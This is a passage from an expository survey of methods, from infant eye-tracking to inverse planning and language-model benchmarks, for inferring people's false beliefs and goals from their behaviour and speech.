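Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) suggest, as a compromise, that 18-month-olds may notice whether someone knows a fact without tracking what the person believes instead. In the case of the closed shop, this would mean realising that the woman hasn't heard about the new hours without concluding that she thinks the shop is open. The toddlers in the large 2025 study of eye movements did not show even this weaker ability, though *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* leaves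 open whether they lacked it or the test failed to reveal it. The infant studies therefore give the optimists little support at present, but they do show how easily trained observers can read a belief into behaviour that has a simpler explanation.

### Where adult judges go wrong

Adults pass the classic test, but they still assume to some extent that other people know what they know. In *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the ‘Real Deal’?*, Wang and Leslie tracked the eyes of adults and preschoolers during a nonverbal false-belief task and found that both groups showed the bias that leads young children to err in the spoken version. They argue that attributing one's own belief to others is a rational first guess. This is close to the crude form of charity, and it has the same drawback, because judges who start out too sure that the woman knows the grocer's new hours will tend to miss her false belief.

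People may also expect others to be more rational than they are, a possibility Baker and colleagues raise themselves. They think people may plan well when walking to get food, in which case judges would be right to assume good planning. But judges may assume the same about areas such as money and risk, where people often plan badly. A model that assumes rationality could then match the judges very well and still be wrong about the people being judged.

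Another well-known bias is to blame people's character for behaviour that their situation explains. A passer-by who sees the woman rattling the grocer's door may think she is scatterbrained, when in fact the owner changed the hours without putting up a notice. In terms of inverse planning, the passer-by blames her planning for a mistake caused by the information available to her. The judges in the second study by Evans and colleagues showed little of this bias, since they preferred false beliefs to weakness of will as explanations. But they had a map that showed the closed shop, and they knew nothing about the walker's character. People who judge a neighbour or an employee usually know less about the situation and have stronger opinions about the person.

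### What agreement can show

A correlation between a program's answers and human judges' answers ignores how high or low the answers are overall. If judges put the chance of a false belief in three scenes at 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and a program puts it at 60, 70 and 80, the correlation is a perfect 1, though they disagree about whether the person is probably mistaken. Averaging the answers of 16 judges reduces the error from their independent mistakes to about a quarter, but doesn't reduce a bias they all share.

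Researchers also adjust their models to fit the judges' answers, which could make any model look good. In an early version of their work, Alanqary and colleagues adjusted theirs separately for every animation and got correlations of 0.88 and 0.89. When they later used one setting for each experiment, the correlations hardly changed, so adjusting for each animation explains little of the agreement.

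Agreement with human judges does rule out some bad interpretations. No judge would say that the woman hates every step she takes and always does what she hates most, so a program that produced this interpretation would fail the test. The pessimists can accept this, because Armstrong and Mindermann think people share assumptions about one another that behaviour alone can't supply. Comparing a program with human judges is a way to check that it has picked up those assumptions. That comparison was enough for Baker and colleagues, who wanted to explain how people infer what others think and want.

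Human judgements are not enough for finding mistakes, because the judges may be making the same ones. Suppose a woman sees a coin land heads six times in a row and bets on tails because she thinks it is due. Judges who think the same will see a sensible bet, and they will mark a program wrong for correctly reporting that she has a false belief. The more common a mistake is, the more likely the judges are to share it.

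Evans and colleagues name finding an alternative to human judgement as one of two priorities for further work, along with more realistic settings. The maze experiments already have an alternative for goals, because the researchers chose what each player wanted. An experimenter could create one for beliefs by controlling what a person sees and hears, as Buttelmann and colleagues did when they had the toy moved behind the adult's back. Their adult was only acting, but an experimenter could do the same to someone who didn't know about the plan.

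## Recovering false beliefs when part of the answer is known

An experimenter can also set people a goal and then try to infer their beliefs. If the observer knows what someone is trying to do, a failure can't be explained by the person wanting something else, so repeated failure of the same kind suggests that the person is mistaken about something. Researchers have tried this with a computer game, professional tennis and schoolwork. Their results help show how much an observer has to know to detect a false belief.

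### Landing a spacecraft with the wrong physics

A driver who skids on an icy road may have braked correctly for a dry one. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat many human errors this way. They assume that people choose well given their internal model (what they expect each action to do), but that this model may be wrong.

Engineers usually learn how a machine responds by recording each action together with what happened next. That doesn't work for an internal model, because the observer needs to know what the person *expected* to happen next, and there is no record of that. Reddy and colleagues infer it from the choice of action, using three equations:

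Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ e^(Q(s, a))

P(a | s) ∝ e^(Q(s, a))

Q(s, a), the "soft Q-value", is how good action a looks to the person in state s. V(s) is how good the state looks, R is the reward and γ discounts the future. The first equation averages over the states s′ that the *person* thinks the action might lead to. The observer knows R, because the experimenter set the task, and sees which actions the person takes. The program searches for the internal model that makes those actions most probable, with a penalty for any Q-values that break the first equation. Each task has its own Q-values, but all share one internal model.

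An invented game shows why the observer needs several tasks. Button A moves a dot left and button B moves it right. The player has one press and earns 2 for moving the dot in the direction the experimenter requested, and 0 otherwise.

| What the player believes | Presses B when asked to go left | Presses B when asked to go right |
|---|---|---|
| A goes left, B goes right (true) | 12% | 88% |
| A goes right, B goes left | 88% | 12% |
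| A does nothing, B goes left | 88% | 50% |

If the experimenter only asks for left, the two false beliefs predict the same presses. Asking for right as well makes it possible to tell them apart. An observer who didn't know what the experimenter had asked for would find it harder to infer a false belief, since someone who presses B 88 per cent of the time may know the controls and want to go right.

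Reddy and colleagues ran into the same ambiguity. With one training task, their program could explain a person's actions by an internal model in which every action leads straight to the target. More tasks rule this out, because the same internal model has to fit attempts to reach different places. In the tiny street with 19 unknowns, 13 would remain once the observer knew the woman's rewards. Each errand with a different known goal would supply three more numbers, so she would have to run at least five errands.

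A second remedy assumes that the person expects only outcomes that some action could really bring about. This is a narrow version of the principle of charity. It helped when simulated users mixed up their buttons in the same way everywhere, but its effect varied when the mix-up changed from place to place.

In a footnote, Reddy and colleagues say that the method could in principle work without known rewards, but in practice this usually makes the correct internal model too hard to learn. One of their simulations supports this claim. A simulated user with scrambled buttons tried to reach targets on a grid of 49 squares. A standard program that assumed the user knew the buttons learned the wrong rewards. A program that estimated the rewards and the internal model together did better than chance. It still did much worse than a program that first learned the internal model from tasks with known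 rewards and then used it to infer the unknown rewards.

Another simulated user believed that objects stop as soon as nothing pushes them, so it kept overshooting its targets or flying off the edge of the screen. From the user's attempts at 49 known tasks, the program correctly recovered all eight numbers describing how the user thought objects moved.

### Twelve people at the controls

Reddy and colleagues tested real people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave nine known tasks. Twelve people practised briefly, then played 45 rounds with help and 45 without.

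The program compared 100 random versions of the game's physics to find those in which the players' unaided attempts would have made the most sense. Game speed mattered far more than engine power or the other settings, and the best-fitting version ran more slowly than the real game. This matches the researchers' observation that people played as though gravity were weaker than it was and often hit the ground.

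To help, the program worked out what each key the player pressed would have done in this slower version of the game, then carried out whichever real action came closest to that result. It did not need to know where the player wanted to land. With help, people made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less often. They also changed what they were doing 84 times a minute instead of 18. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

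Players did better with the help, but this is only indirect evidence of what they believed. The help cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, and a slower game would also have helped someone who understood the physics perfectly but had slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues accept that people who know the real physics may plan with a simplified version because the real one is too hard to calculate with, which would make the error one of planning rather than belief. Players did say that they understood the physics better when they had help, although the physics had not changed. They might well say this if the craft now did what they thought it should, but people may say the same of any game that gets easier.

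The study also provides little evidence about individuals. The program that helped each player had learned from earlier players, and when Reddy and colleagues fitted a model to each player separately, they got the same model each time. They may have found an error that nearly everyone makes when they first play the game, whereas the observer of the closed shop is looking for an error that one woman makes and her neighbours don't.

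### What a foraging animal assumes

Experimenters cannot tell an animal what to aim for, and they don't know how much it dislikes effort. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, try to work out this dislike and the animal's assumptions at the same time. In their task, food comes and goes unseen in two boxes, and a colour on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether it contains food. The animal can walk between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest in the middle. An animal that rarely presses the button may think that food is scarce, or it may dislike pressing.

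To separate these explanations, Wu and colleagues assume that the animal knows how the task works but may be wrong about numbers such as how often food appears. They also assume it sees the same colours as the experimenter and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Its beliefs at any moment then follow from a few numbers and a record of what it has seen.

The program starts with guessed values for the animal's assumptions and costs. It calculates what the animal probably believed at each step, adjusts the values to make the animal's actions more likely, and repeats this process until the fit stops improving.

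The test used a simulated animal. When the first box was empty, food appeared in it with a probability of 15 per cent per step, but the animal assumed 20 per cent. Pressing the button cost the animal 0.3 of the value of a piece of food. After 5,000 steps, the program had approximately recovered the animal's assumptions and costs. Wu and colleagues note that its estimate of the animal's view of the food supply was too optimistic, and that this was offset by too high an estimate of the cost of pressing. A second simulated animal, built from the recovered numbers, took each action about as often as the original and spent about as long in each place. Wu and colleagues expect more data to reduce the discrepancy, but the test shows that errors about an animal's beliefs and costs can offset each other, which makes them hard to detect from its behaviour.

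*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) extends the method to a task called catching fireflies. A target flashes briefly on a virtual plain, and the player has to steer to where it was and stop. The player can judge its movement only from the texture of the ground streaming past, so it gradually loses track of its position. A player that stops short may have misjudged its speed, or may not think the reward worth the journey.

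In a later paper with the same title, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) account for the experimenter's uncertainty about what the player sensed. They train a neural network to play well under any combination of assumptions and rewards in a given range, then search for the combination that best explains a particular player's behavior. The search averages over 50 samples of what the player might have sensed. The recovered values came close to the true ones.

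Neuroscientists already use the firefly task with real animals, but the assumptions recovered in these three papers all belong to simulated players, which the researchers built to satisfy their model. Daptardar and colleagues call finding both rewards and assumptions "in general, an ill-posed problem", which becomes solvable if the model is constrained enough. They also warn that even if the model fit a real animal's behavior well, that would not show that the animal works the way the model describes. The simulations therefore show that the method can work if animals plan well and are wrong only about a few numbers, but not whether real animals meet those conditions.

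### Players who want to win

An observer of professional sport can usually take the players' goal for granted. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) examines how leading players choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. Servers vary the direction so that the receiver can't guess it. In the standard theory, they should vary it so that every serving strategy gives the same chance of winning. If one gave a better chance, the server should use it more.

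A server who keeps mixing directions therefore seems to believe that they are equally good, and match records can test this belief. Suppose a player who mixes serves to the left and to the body wins 66 per cent of points with the first and 60 per cent with the second, in the same situation. If the player only wants to win and knows how to choose, the player must be wrong about at least one of those figures. Assuming that the player's goal is to win, an economist can work out which winning chances would make the player's serves sensible and compare them with the real ones.

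Anderson and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that every serving strategy gives the same chance of winning the service game. They then worked backwards from the end of the game to find the best serves at each score. For most of the elite servers, this strategy gave a significantly higher chance of winning than their own. According to GCER's *Fall 2022 Featured Research Profile* (2022), from the Georgetown University economics group behind the work, even Federer, Nadal and Djokovic could have won more often by changing where they served.

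This is better evidence about false beliefs than most, because the players have practised for years and have a lot at stake. But a server could know the odds for every direction and still fail to work out what they imply at each score. The calculated strategy is also the best reply to how opponents already play, and they might adapt if the server changed. Other economists found that the win rates of professional men were consistent with the standard theory, so the size of the mistake is in dispute. The players' goal is also uncertain, since some may enjoy winning a point with an unreturned serve more than winning it after a long rally.

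The goal is even clearer in chess, which Rawat and Rust use as an example of a known reward, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. But both players can see the whole board and know the rules, so a player who loses a queen is more likely to have failed to look ahead than to have misunderstood the position. An observer who knows the goal still needs other information to tell whether a mistake came from a false belief or from poor planning. Reddy and colleagues could attribute errors to beliefs only because they assumed that their players planned almost perfectly.

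### Students who follow the wrong rule

A teacher sets the problem and knows the correct method, so a student's mistakes can be unusually informative about what the student believes. Reddy and colleagues describe how Anna Rafferty, Thomas Griffiths and their colleagues used inverse planning to infer students' false beliefs from their actions in settings such as educational games, and to choose hints and feedback for each student. Rafferty, Griffiths and their colleagues also applied the approach to algebra.

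Suppose a student solving 2x + 3 = 11 writes 2x = 14. The student may think that a number keeps its sign when it moves to the other side of the equals sign, or may know the correct rule and have slipped. Suppose also that 10 per cent of students believe the wrong rule and make this step 90 per cent of the time, while other students make it by accident 4 per cent of the time. After one such step, the probability that the student believes the wrong rule is 71 per cent. After the same mistake in a second problem, it is 98 per cent.

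This comes closer than anything else so far to detecting a mistaken rule of conduct. It works because algebra determines which rule is right, but there is no established correct answer against which to check the woman's rule about the family grocer.

The method of Rafferty and colleagues chooses from a fixed list of possible misunderstandings, whereas the lander program can adjust continuous quantities. A list is easier to search and gives the teacher a usable diagnosis, as long as it includes the student's misunderstanding. The student's goal may also differ from the one the teacher assumes, especially in an educational game, where a bored student may be trying to see what happens when the spaceship explodes.

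### What happens if the model of error is wrong

All these methods depend on a roughly correct idea of how people go wrong. In 2021, the simulations in *Human irrationality* tested what happens without one. The researchers used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to score the answers. Two of their eight kinds of irrationality are false beliefs about how the world works. One is the illusion of control, and the other is optimism or pessimism, in which the person adjusts the probability of each outcome according to how good it is:

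believed probability ∝ true probability × e^(ω × value)

Suppose that the grocer's is open half the time, that finding it open is worth 10 to the woman and finding it closed 0, and that ω is 0.2. She will then believe there is an 88 per cent chance that it is open. The trip seems worth 8.8 to her, so she prefers it to the supermarket's 6, although it is really worth 5. An observer who assumes that she knows the odds and errs only at random will see her make this choice repeatedly, and would have to conclude that she values finding the grocer's open at more than 12.

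Some of the simulations used small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions, so an observer who learned nothing would assign each a probability of 1.6 per cent. The researchers found that treating a systematic error as random noise can leave the observer worse off than making no inference. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far off to consider. An observer who assumes noise concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one.

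However, the observer's model did not have to be exact. In many cases, an observer that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noise. So did an observer that confused two kinds of short-sightedness. These results are encouraging, but the observer was tested on recovering what people valued, and the kind of error was supplied beforehand.

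In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) assign preferences to language models to try to make the reward function known in advance. They told three models, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, to adopt profiles such as caring only about the environment. The models then played three games in which private gain can conflict with the common good. In each game, the researchers told the model exactly what rule its partner would follow, which left little room for false beliefs about the partner.

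Abels and colleagues fitted each model's preferences together with five ways in which its choices might fall short:

- choosing inconsistently between options of similar value;
- giving too little weight to later rounds;
- looking only one step ahead;
- repeating or avoiding the previous move;
- choosing at random now and then.

The inferred preferences followed the assigned ones fairly closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. But when the assigned weight on the environment was 1, the average inferred weight was 0.99 in one game, 0.88 in another and only 0.42 in the third, where players shared a resource that could run out.

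When Abels and colleagues removed the five shortcomings and assumed nearly perfect play, their predictions of new choices got worse on every measure. Predictions also got worse when they kept the shortcomings but fixed the preferences at the assigned values. The language models may not have fully adopted the preferences they were given. Alternatively, they may have a sixth shortcoming whose effects were mistaken for preferences in the fitting. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and shortcomings together does not uniquely separate them. Assigned preferences are therefore a less reliable guide to a model's actual preferences than they appear, and the same may be true of people who receive instructions in an experiment.

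Measuring preferences separately did not solve the problem either. The researchers gave the same language models 15 sets of simple choices, such as how to divide money. Without an assigned profile, the models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and the other party's in these choices, but almost none to the partner's payoff in the games. Preferences inferred from one game were generally a better guide to another game than preferences measured from the simple choices.

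### Which mistakes in everyday life offer a fixed point

In each of these cases, the researchers settled part of the problem before the inference began.

| Case | What the observer takes as known | What the observer assumes about choices | What remains to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | The goal and the real physics | Nearly the best, given the person's beliefs | How the person expects the craft to move |
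| Foraging and fireflies | The structure of the task | Nearly the best, given the animal's beliefs and costs | A few assumptions and costs |
| Tennis | The goal of winning | The server can work out the best serves | How good the server thinks each serve is |
| Algebra | The problem and the correct rule | The student follows a listed rule, with slips | Which rule the student follows |
| Language models in games | The partner's rule | Five listed shortcomings | Preferences, and how strong each shortcoming is |

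The foraging work infers costs and beliefs together, but it reduces both to a handful of numbers and assumes that the animal plans well. None of these studies recovers goals, beliefs and planning errors from behaviour when all three are unknown.

Some everyday activities also make a person's goal easy to identify. A driver who has entered a destination into a navigation system has declared a goal, so a wrong turn at the same junction every morning suggests a false belief about the road. A person assembling a bookcase is usually trying to build the one shown in the instructions. Someone who types an old password three times clearly wants to log in and probably thinks the password is still valid.

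Knowing the goal of the woman at the closed shop helps less than one might expect. In the earlier calculation, the probability that she falsely believed the grocer's was open rose from 20 to 56 per cent after the observer saw her walk there. If the observer had known from the start that she preferred the grocer's, it would have risen to 69 per cent. The remaining doubt comes from the chance that she knew it was closed and went anyway, perhaps by mistake.

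Her belief also disappears as soon as she tries the door. Reddy and colleagues assumed that their players' internal models stayed the same from round to round. That is reasonable for a feel for gravity, which takes long practice to correct. But a belief about opening hours may last only one errand, so an observer has very little behaviour to infer it from.

Observers find it even harder to know part of the answer in advance for the decisions that matter most to people. Someone who saves little for old age may expect to die young, may wrongly expect a generous pension, or may care more about the present. Nobody assigned this person the goal of a comfortable retirement, and there is no agreed figure for how much to give up now for comfort later. The observer also cannot change the goal and watch again, because most people save for retirement only once.

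## Whether language supplies what behaviour leaves out

An observer who wants to know why someone saves so little for old age can ask. If the person expects a generous state pension that doesn't exist, the observer has found a false belief without modelling how the person plans. The woman outside the closed grocer's could likewise say, "I thought it was open." Optimists also point out that people constantly explain one another's mistakes in writing, and that companies train large language models to predict such text. A language model may therefore have picked up the assumptions about people that, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, no record of behaviour can supply. Pessimists reply that speech is also behaviour, so an observer has to interpret it like everything else people do.

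### What a sentence adds to a walk

Speech can sometimes distinguish people whose other choices would all be the same. The two women with the rain tickets would choose alike for the rest of their lives, although one thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent and the other thinks it is 25. An observer can tell them apart by asking how likely rain is. This works only if both answer sincerely and mean the same thing by "25 per cent". Nothing they do with the tickets can confirm that, so the theorem still holds. But it is a much smaller assumption than one about what money is worth to each woman in the rain, and people make it whenever they ask a question.

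How strongly a statement counts as evidence of a belief depends on why people make it. In the earlier calculation, the woman's walk raised to 56 per cent the probability that she falsely believed the shop was open. Suppose that someone with that belief would say "I thought it was open" 90 per cent of the time, and someone who knew it was closed would say the same thing 20 per cent of the time, to avoid looking silly. Her saying it then raises the probability to 85 per cent. If people who knew were just as likely to say it, the probability would stay at 56 per cent. The observer needs other evidence of how often people make such excuses.

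She may also be sincere but wrong about herself. Perhaps she walked there out of habit, found the door locked, and concluded that she must have thought it was open. She is then guessing what she believed from the same evidence that a passer-by has.

A machine that listens to her could face three tasks. She may say, "The grocer's is open today," which is false, and the machine can contradict her if it knows the hours. She may ask, "What does the grocer's have on offer this afternoon?", which assumes the shop is open, and the machine has to find that unstated assumption before it can correct it. Or she may say, "I always buy from the family shop." This may be true, and the machine would have to judge whether the principle behind it is mistaken. A machine could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the others.

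### Sentences about what someone believes

Before a machine can use talk about beliefs, it needs to connect that talk with behaviour. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, did this for the maze game with coloured gems, with some of the keys hidden in boxes. A language model translates a sentence such as "the player believes that there is a red key in box 1" into a logical formula, which reads roughly:

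believes(player, there is some k such that k is a key, k is red, and k is inside box 1)

An inverse planning program then uses the player's moves to assign a probability to every combination of goal and box contents. The sentence's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations in which it is true. If a player who needs a blue key walks past box 1, the program assigns a low probability to the sentence that the player believes there is a blue key in it. The researchers asked 100 people to rate such sentences as they watched, and the program's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.92.

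This program cannot find a false belief, because it assumes that the player knows where all the keys are. "She believes the key is in the box" therefore always has the same probability as "the key is in the box". The study did, however, reveal something about how people use the word "believes". Their ratings seemed to ignore how likely the belief was beforehand, and fitted this formula better than the usual form of Bayes' rule:

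rating = P(actions | sentence true) / [P(actions | sentence true) + P(actions | sentence false)]

In the closed-shop example, the woman walks to the grocer's with probability 0.5 if she thinks it is open, averaged over her possible preferences, and 0.1 if she knows it is closed. The formula gives "she thinks it is open" a rating of 0.5/0.6, or 83 per cent. It gives the same rating even if she walked past the notice yesterday, which makes the probability of a false belief only 9 per cent. If people judge errands as they judge mazes, a program that learned to talk about beliefs as they do would report false beliefs too readily.

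In the successor program, which infers where players think the keys are, Ying and colleagues allowed the player to be unsure or wrong. They also gave everyday words numerical cut-offs, fitted to people's ratings. In their model, a player "believes" something if she thinks it at least 75 per cent likely, is "certain" of it at 95 per cent, and thinks it "might" be so at 20 per cent. By this standard, the woman could set out for the grocer's thinking it 65 per cent likely to be open, without believing that it is.

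For this study, people wrote more than 460 sentences about the players' beliefs, and other people rated a selection of them. The program's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.76, but the correlation fell to 0.10 when the researchers made the program assume that players already knew where the keys were. The researchers also gave two language models from 2024 pictures, a full written account of the player's moves and some example ratings. GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.52 and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.22. GPT-4o often gave high ratings to sentences that people found quite unlikely, as if it could not count evidence against a belief.

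### A language model that writes the model of the person

In both of these studies, researchers wrote the model of the maze and the player by hand. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write it instead. Their system, LIRAS, takes a written description of a situation, a series of pictures of someone moving around a grid, and a question about what that person thinks or wants.

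Suppose the description is of a woman who is out to buy food. She can go to a family grocer's or a supermarket, and she has to be at the corner to see whether the grocer's is open. LIRAS would process this description in four steps.

1. **The world.** The language model turns the description into a short program in a planning language. The program lists the kinds of object, the facts that can be true or false ("the grocer's is open") and the actions ("walk to the corner"), with their effects. If the program doesn't run, the language model writes another.
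2. **The person.** The language model lists what the woman might believe at the start, which shop she might prefer, and what she can see from where. If the description had said that she could see everything, it could leave her beliefs out.
3. **The pictures.** A model that can read images goes through each picture square by square and records what is there. LIRAS then works out which action leads from one picture to the next.
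4. **The inference.** A separate Bayesian program calculates how probable each possible history of her mind is.

The last step uses this formula, in which m is her state of mind, s the situation and a her action, and the product runs over all the steps t from 1 to T:

P(m₀, …, m_T | s, a) ∝ P(m₀) × ∏ P(m_t | s_{t−1}, m_{t−1}) × P(a_t | m_t, s_{t−1})

As in Baker and colleagues' model, the terms cover the person's starting beliefs and preferences, how her beliefs change with what she sees, and how likely she then is to act as she did.

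LIRAS treats all starting states of mind as equally likely. With two possible preferences and two possible beliefs, each of the four combinations starts at 25 per cent. Using the same chances as before, when she sets out for the grocer's, the probability that she prefers it and believes it is open rises to 75 per cent, and each of the other combinations falls to about 8 per cent. The probability that she believes the grocer's is open is therefore 83 per cent. When she reaches the corner and sees the shutters, her belief becomes "closed" in all four combinations. But LIRAS keeps the whole history, so it can still report that she probably set out with a false belief.

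The 83 per cent figure depends on the equal starting odds, which don't reflect anything she might have heard about the hours. The language model supplies the possible beliefs, but in this version of LIRAS it does not set how likely each one is.

Ying, Truong and colleagues used a small language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and compared the results with human judgements. The table gives some of the correlations. In the second column, Gemini wrote the same models of the world and the person, but then answered the question itself.

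| What people judged | LIRAS | Without the Bayesian program | OpenAI o3 alone | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a student believed about food trucks | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 | −0.03 |
| Which food the student liked | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| How costly an astronaut found each terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 | −0.17 |
| Which gem a player wanted | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| The same, if keys can be used again | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
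| The same, if keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |

The second column shows how much the Bayesian program contributes. Writing down a good model of the student did little to help Gemini 2.0 Flash when it also had to do the inference. The reasoning model o3 did much better alone, and beat LIRAS on three of the study's nine measures. All these language models are from 2025 or earlier, so the table is weak evidence of how current ones would do alone.

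Only the food-truck test asked about beliefs, and its 0.80 needs some caution because Baker and colleagues' rule of thumb, which contains no beliefs, reached 0.77 on nearly the same animations. The rows about keys are better evidence of what language adds. In one pair of tests, people saw a player make exactly the same moves, but only some people read that a key could open several doors. That made a gem behind two doors a more likely goal, and people changed their answers accordingly. LIRAS did too, but the language models alone still chose the nearer gem.

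For LIRAS, the researchers still had to list the available actions and spell out rules, such as that people cannot walk through buildings. The system also assumes that people act efficiently on their beliefs, so it cannot infer that the woman forgot it was Wednesday. The language model now has to generate the hypotheses that a researcher used to supply, and if it omits the possibility that she wanted the walk, the Bayesian program will never evaluate it.

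### When the person is mistaken

LAIP, the system in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, relies more on the language model. In the example of the walker who turns back from a closed Japanese restaurant and eats Chinese food, GPT-4o first suggests 20 hypotheses about what the walker likes. For each one, it then estimates how likely a person with those tastes would be to make each move. LAIP combines the estimates using Bayes' rule. It gave a probability of 48.4 per cent to the hypothesis that fits the walk best, a preference for Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o gave that hypothesis 1.2 per cent when asked directly and 11.9 per cent when asked to reason through the same steps in a single answer. With two other prompting methods, the estimated probability that the walker liked Chinese food best rose because the walker ended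 up eating it.

Researchers have also tried these methods on MMToM-QA, a set of questions about people looking for things in a flat. Some questions are about what a person is looking for when they have a false belief about where things are. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from written descriptions alone.

| | Goal of a person with a false belief | All questions about goals |
|---|---|---|
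| Humans | 76.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 42.7 | 34.0 |
| o3-mini alone | 38.6 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 44.0 | 51.4 |
| LAIP with GPT-4 | 46.6 | 67.5 |
| Bayesian planner with Llama 3.1 405B | 75.5 | 72.9 |

LAIP doubled GPT-4's overall score but hardly helped when the person was mistaken. Most of the gain came from questions in which the person's belief changes partway through. The score on those questions rose from 2.7 to 80.4 per cent.

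The system in the last row comes from *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*. Its authors trained a small language model on 1,000 simulated videos of people in a household, then used it to steer a large one:

steered probability of an action ∝ large model × (small model after training / small model before training)

If training doubles the small model's probability that someone who wants wine will open the cabinet, the large model's probability doubles too, before rescaling. Given both video and text, the system answered 81.3 per cent of all questions correctly, compared with 93.0 per cent for people and 44.0 per cent for GPT-4V. Its training videos were set in the same kind of simulated flat as the test, but it did nearly as well in unfamiliar settings such as a medieval castle.

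All these systems infer unstated assumptions, so they are evidence that machines can find a false belief that nobody stated. But the evidence comes from small artificial worlds in which researchers had decided in advance most of what a person could be wrong about.

### Acting as if a falsehood were true

LAIP relies on the language model to predict what someone with a given belief would do. If a model has the information that the shop is closed and can't exclude it from its predictions, it will predict that the woman goes to the supermarket whatever she believes. It will then fail to treat her walk as a sign of a false belief.

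*SimpleToM* (2024) tests this step separately. It gives models short stories in which a character is unaware of something, and asks whether the character knows it, what they will do next, and whether that behaviour is reasonable. In a story about the closed shop, a model might correctly answer that the woman doesn't know it has closed, then predict that she will turn round before she gets there. The best models of the time were generally good at the question about knowledge but much worse at predicting behaviour. GPT-3.5 predicted correctly only 7.6 per cent of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B less than 40 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, reached 84.1 per cent. Since that is a large improvement within one generation of models, the weakness may have shrunk a good deal since.

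More recently, *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested whether language models can keep up a mistaken belief during a conversation. Seven models had to play a pupil who had given a wrong answer in mathematics, such as 63 for 182 − 125, which comes from always taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The prompt included the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. A simulated teacher then addressed that misconception, addressed a different one, or said only that the answer was wrong.

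A pupil who really held the misconception should change to the right answer mainly when the teacher addresses it. Do and colleagues measured this with a score:

score = F_T − ½ × (F_M + F_G)

F_T is how often the simulated pupil switches to the right answer after feedback on the actual misconception, F_M after feedback on a different one, and F_G after only "that's wrong". For GPT-OSS-120B on one set of arithmetic problems, the three rates were 96, 94 and 93 per cent, which gives a score of about 0.02. The other models, from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families, scored between 0 and 0.14. Any hint of an error led the models to solve the problem properly, and this happened more with models that were better at mathematics. A real pupil may also find the right answer after hearing only that the first one was wrong, so a realistic score would be below 1, but scores this low mean that the misconception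 played almost no role.

Several of the stronger models could infer the misconception without being told it. In a further test, the models had to explain the wrong answer before the teacher replied, and these models gave explanations that another language model judged to be coherent and to match the true misconception. But they dropped the mistaken rule as soon as the teacher spoke. Additional training on examples of faithful pupils raised the score by up to 0.56, so the failure isn't built into language models. It may be a side effect of training them to give correct answers.

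### "Do I believe that?"

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can keep a person's belief separate from the facts. One kind of question has the form "I believe that the grocer's is open. Do I believe that the grocer's is open?" The right answer is yes, even if the shop is closed. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, confirmed such false beliefs only 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent when the belief belonged to a third person.

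The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy in recognising a user's belief was 98.2 per cent when the belief was true and 64.4 per cent when it was false. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. Yet the newest models were more than 90 per cent reliable at judging whether a statement was true, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*. They could recognise that a statement was false but often denied that the user believed it.

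Nguyen and Salim (2026) offer an explanation in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They put the same question to ten models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families in 18 different wordings. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, and with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was higher for false claims. The five largest models did well with "I am 80% confident", but at "100% confident" their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points.

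The models' written reasoning suggests why. In about 43 per cent of the cases that Nguyen and Salim sampled, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true, although the question did not ask for this. When it did this with a false claim, it answered the question correctly only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent otherwise. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", while telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2 per cent. These models can evidently represent a user's false belief, but by default they judge whether it is true instead.

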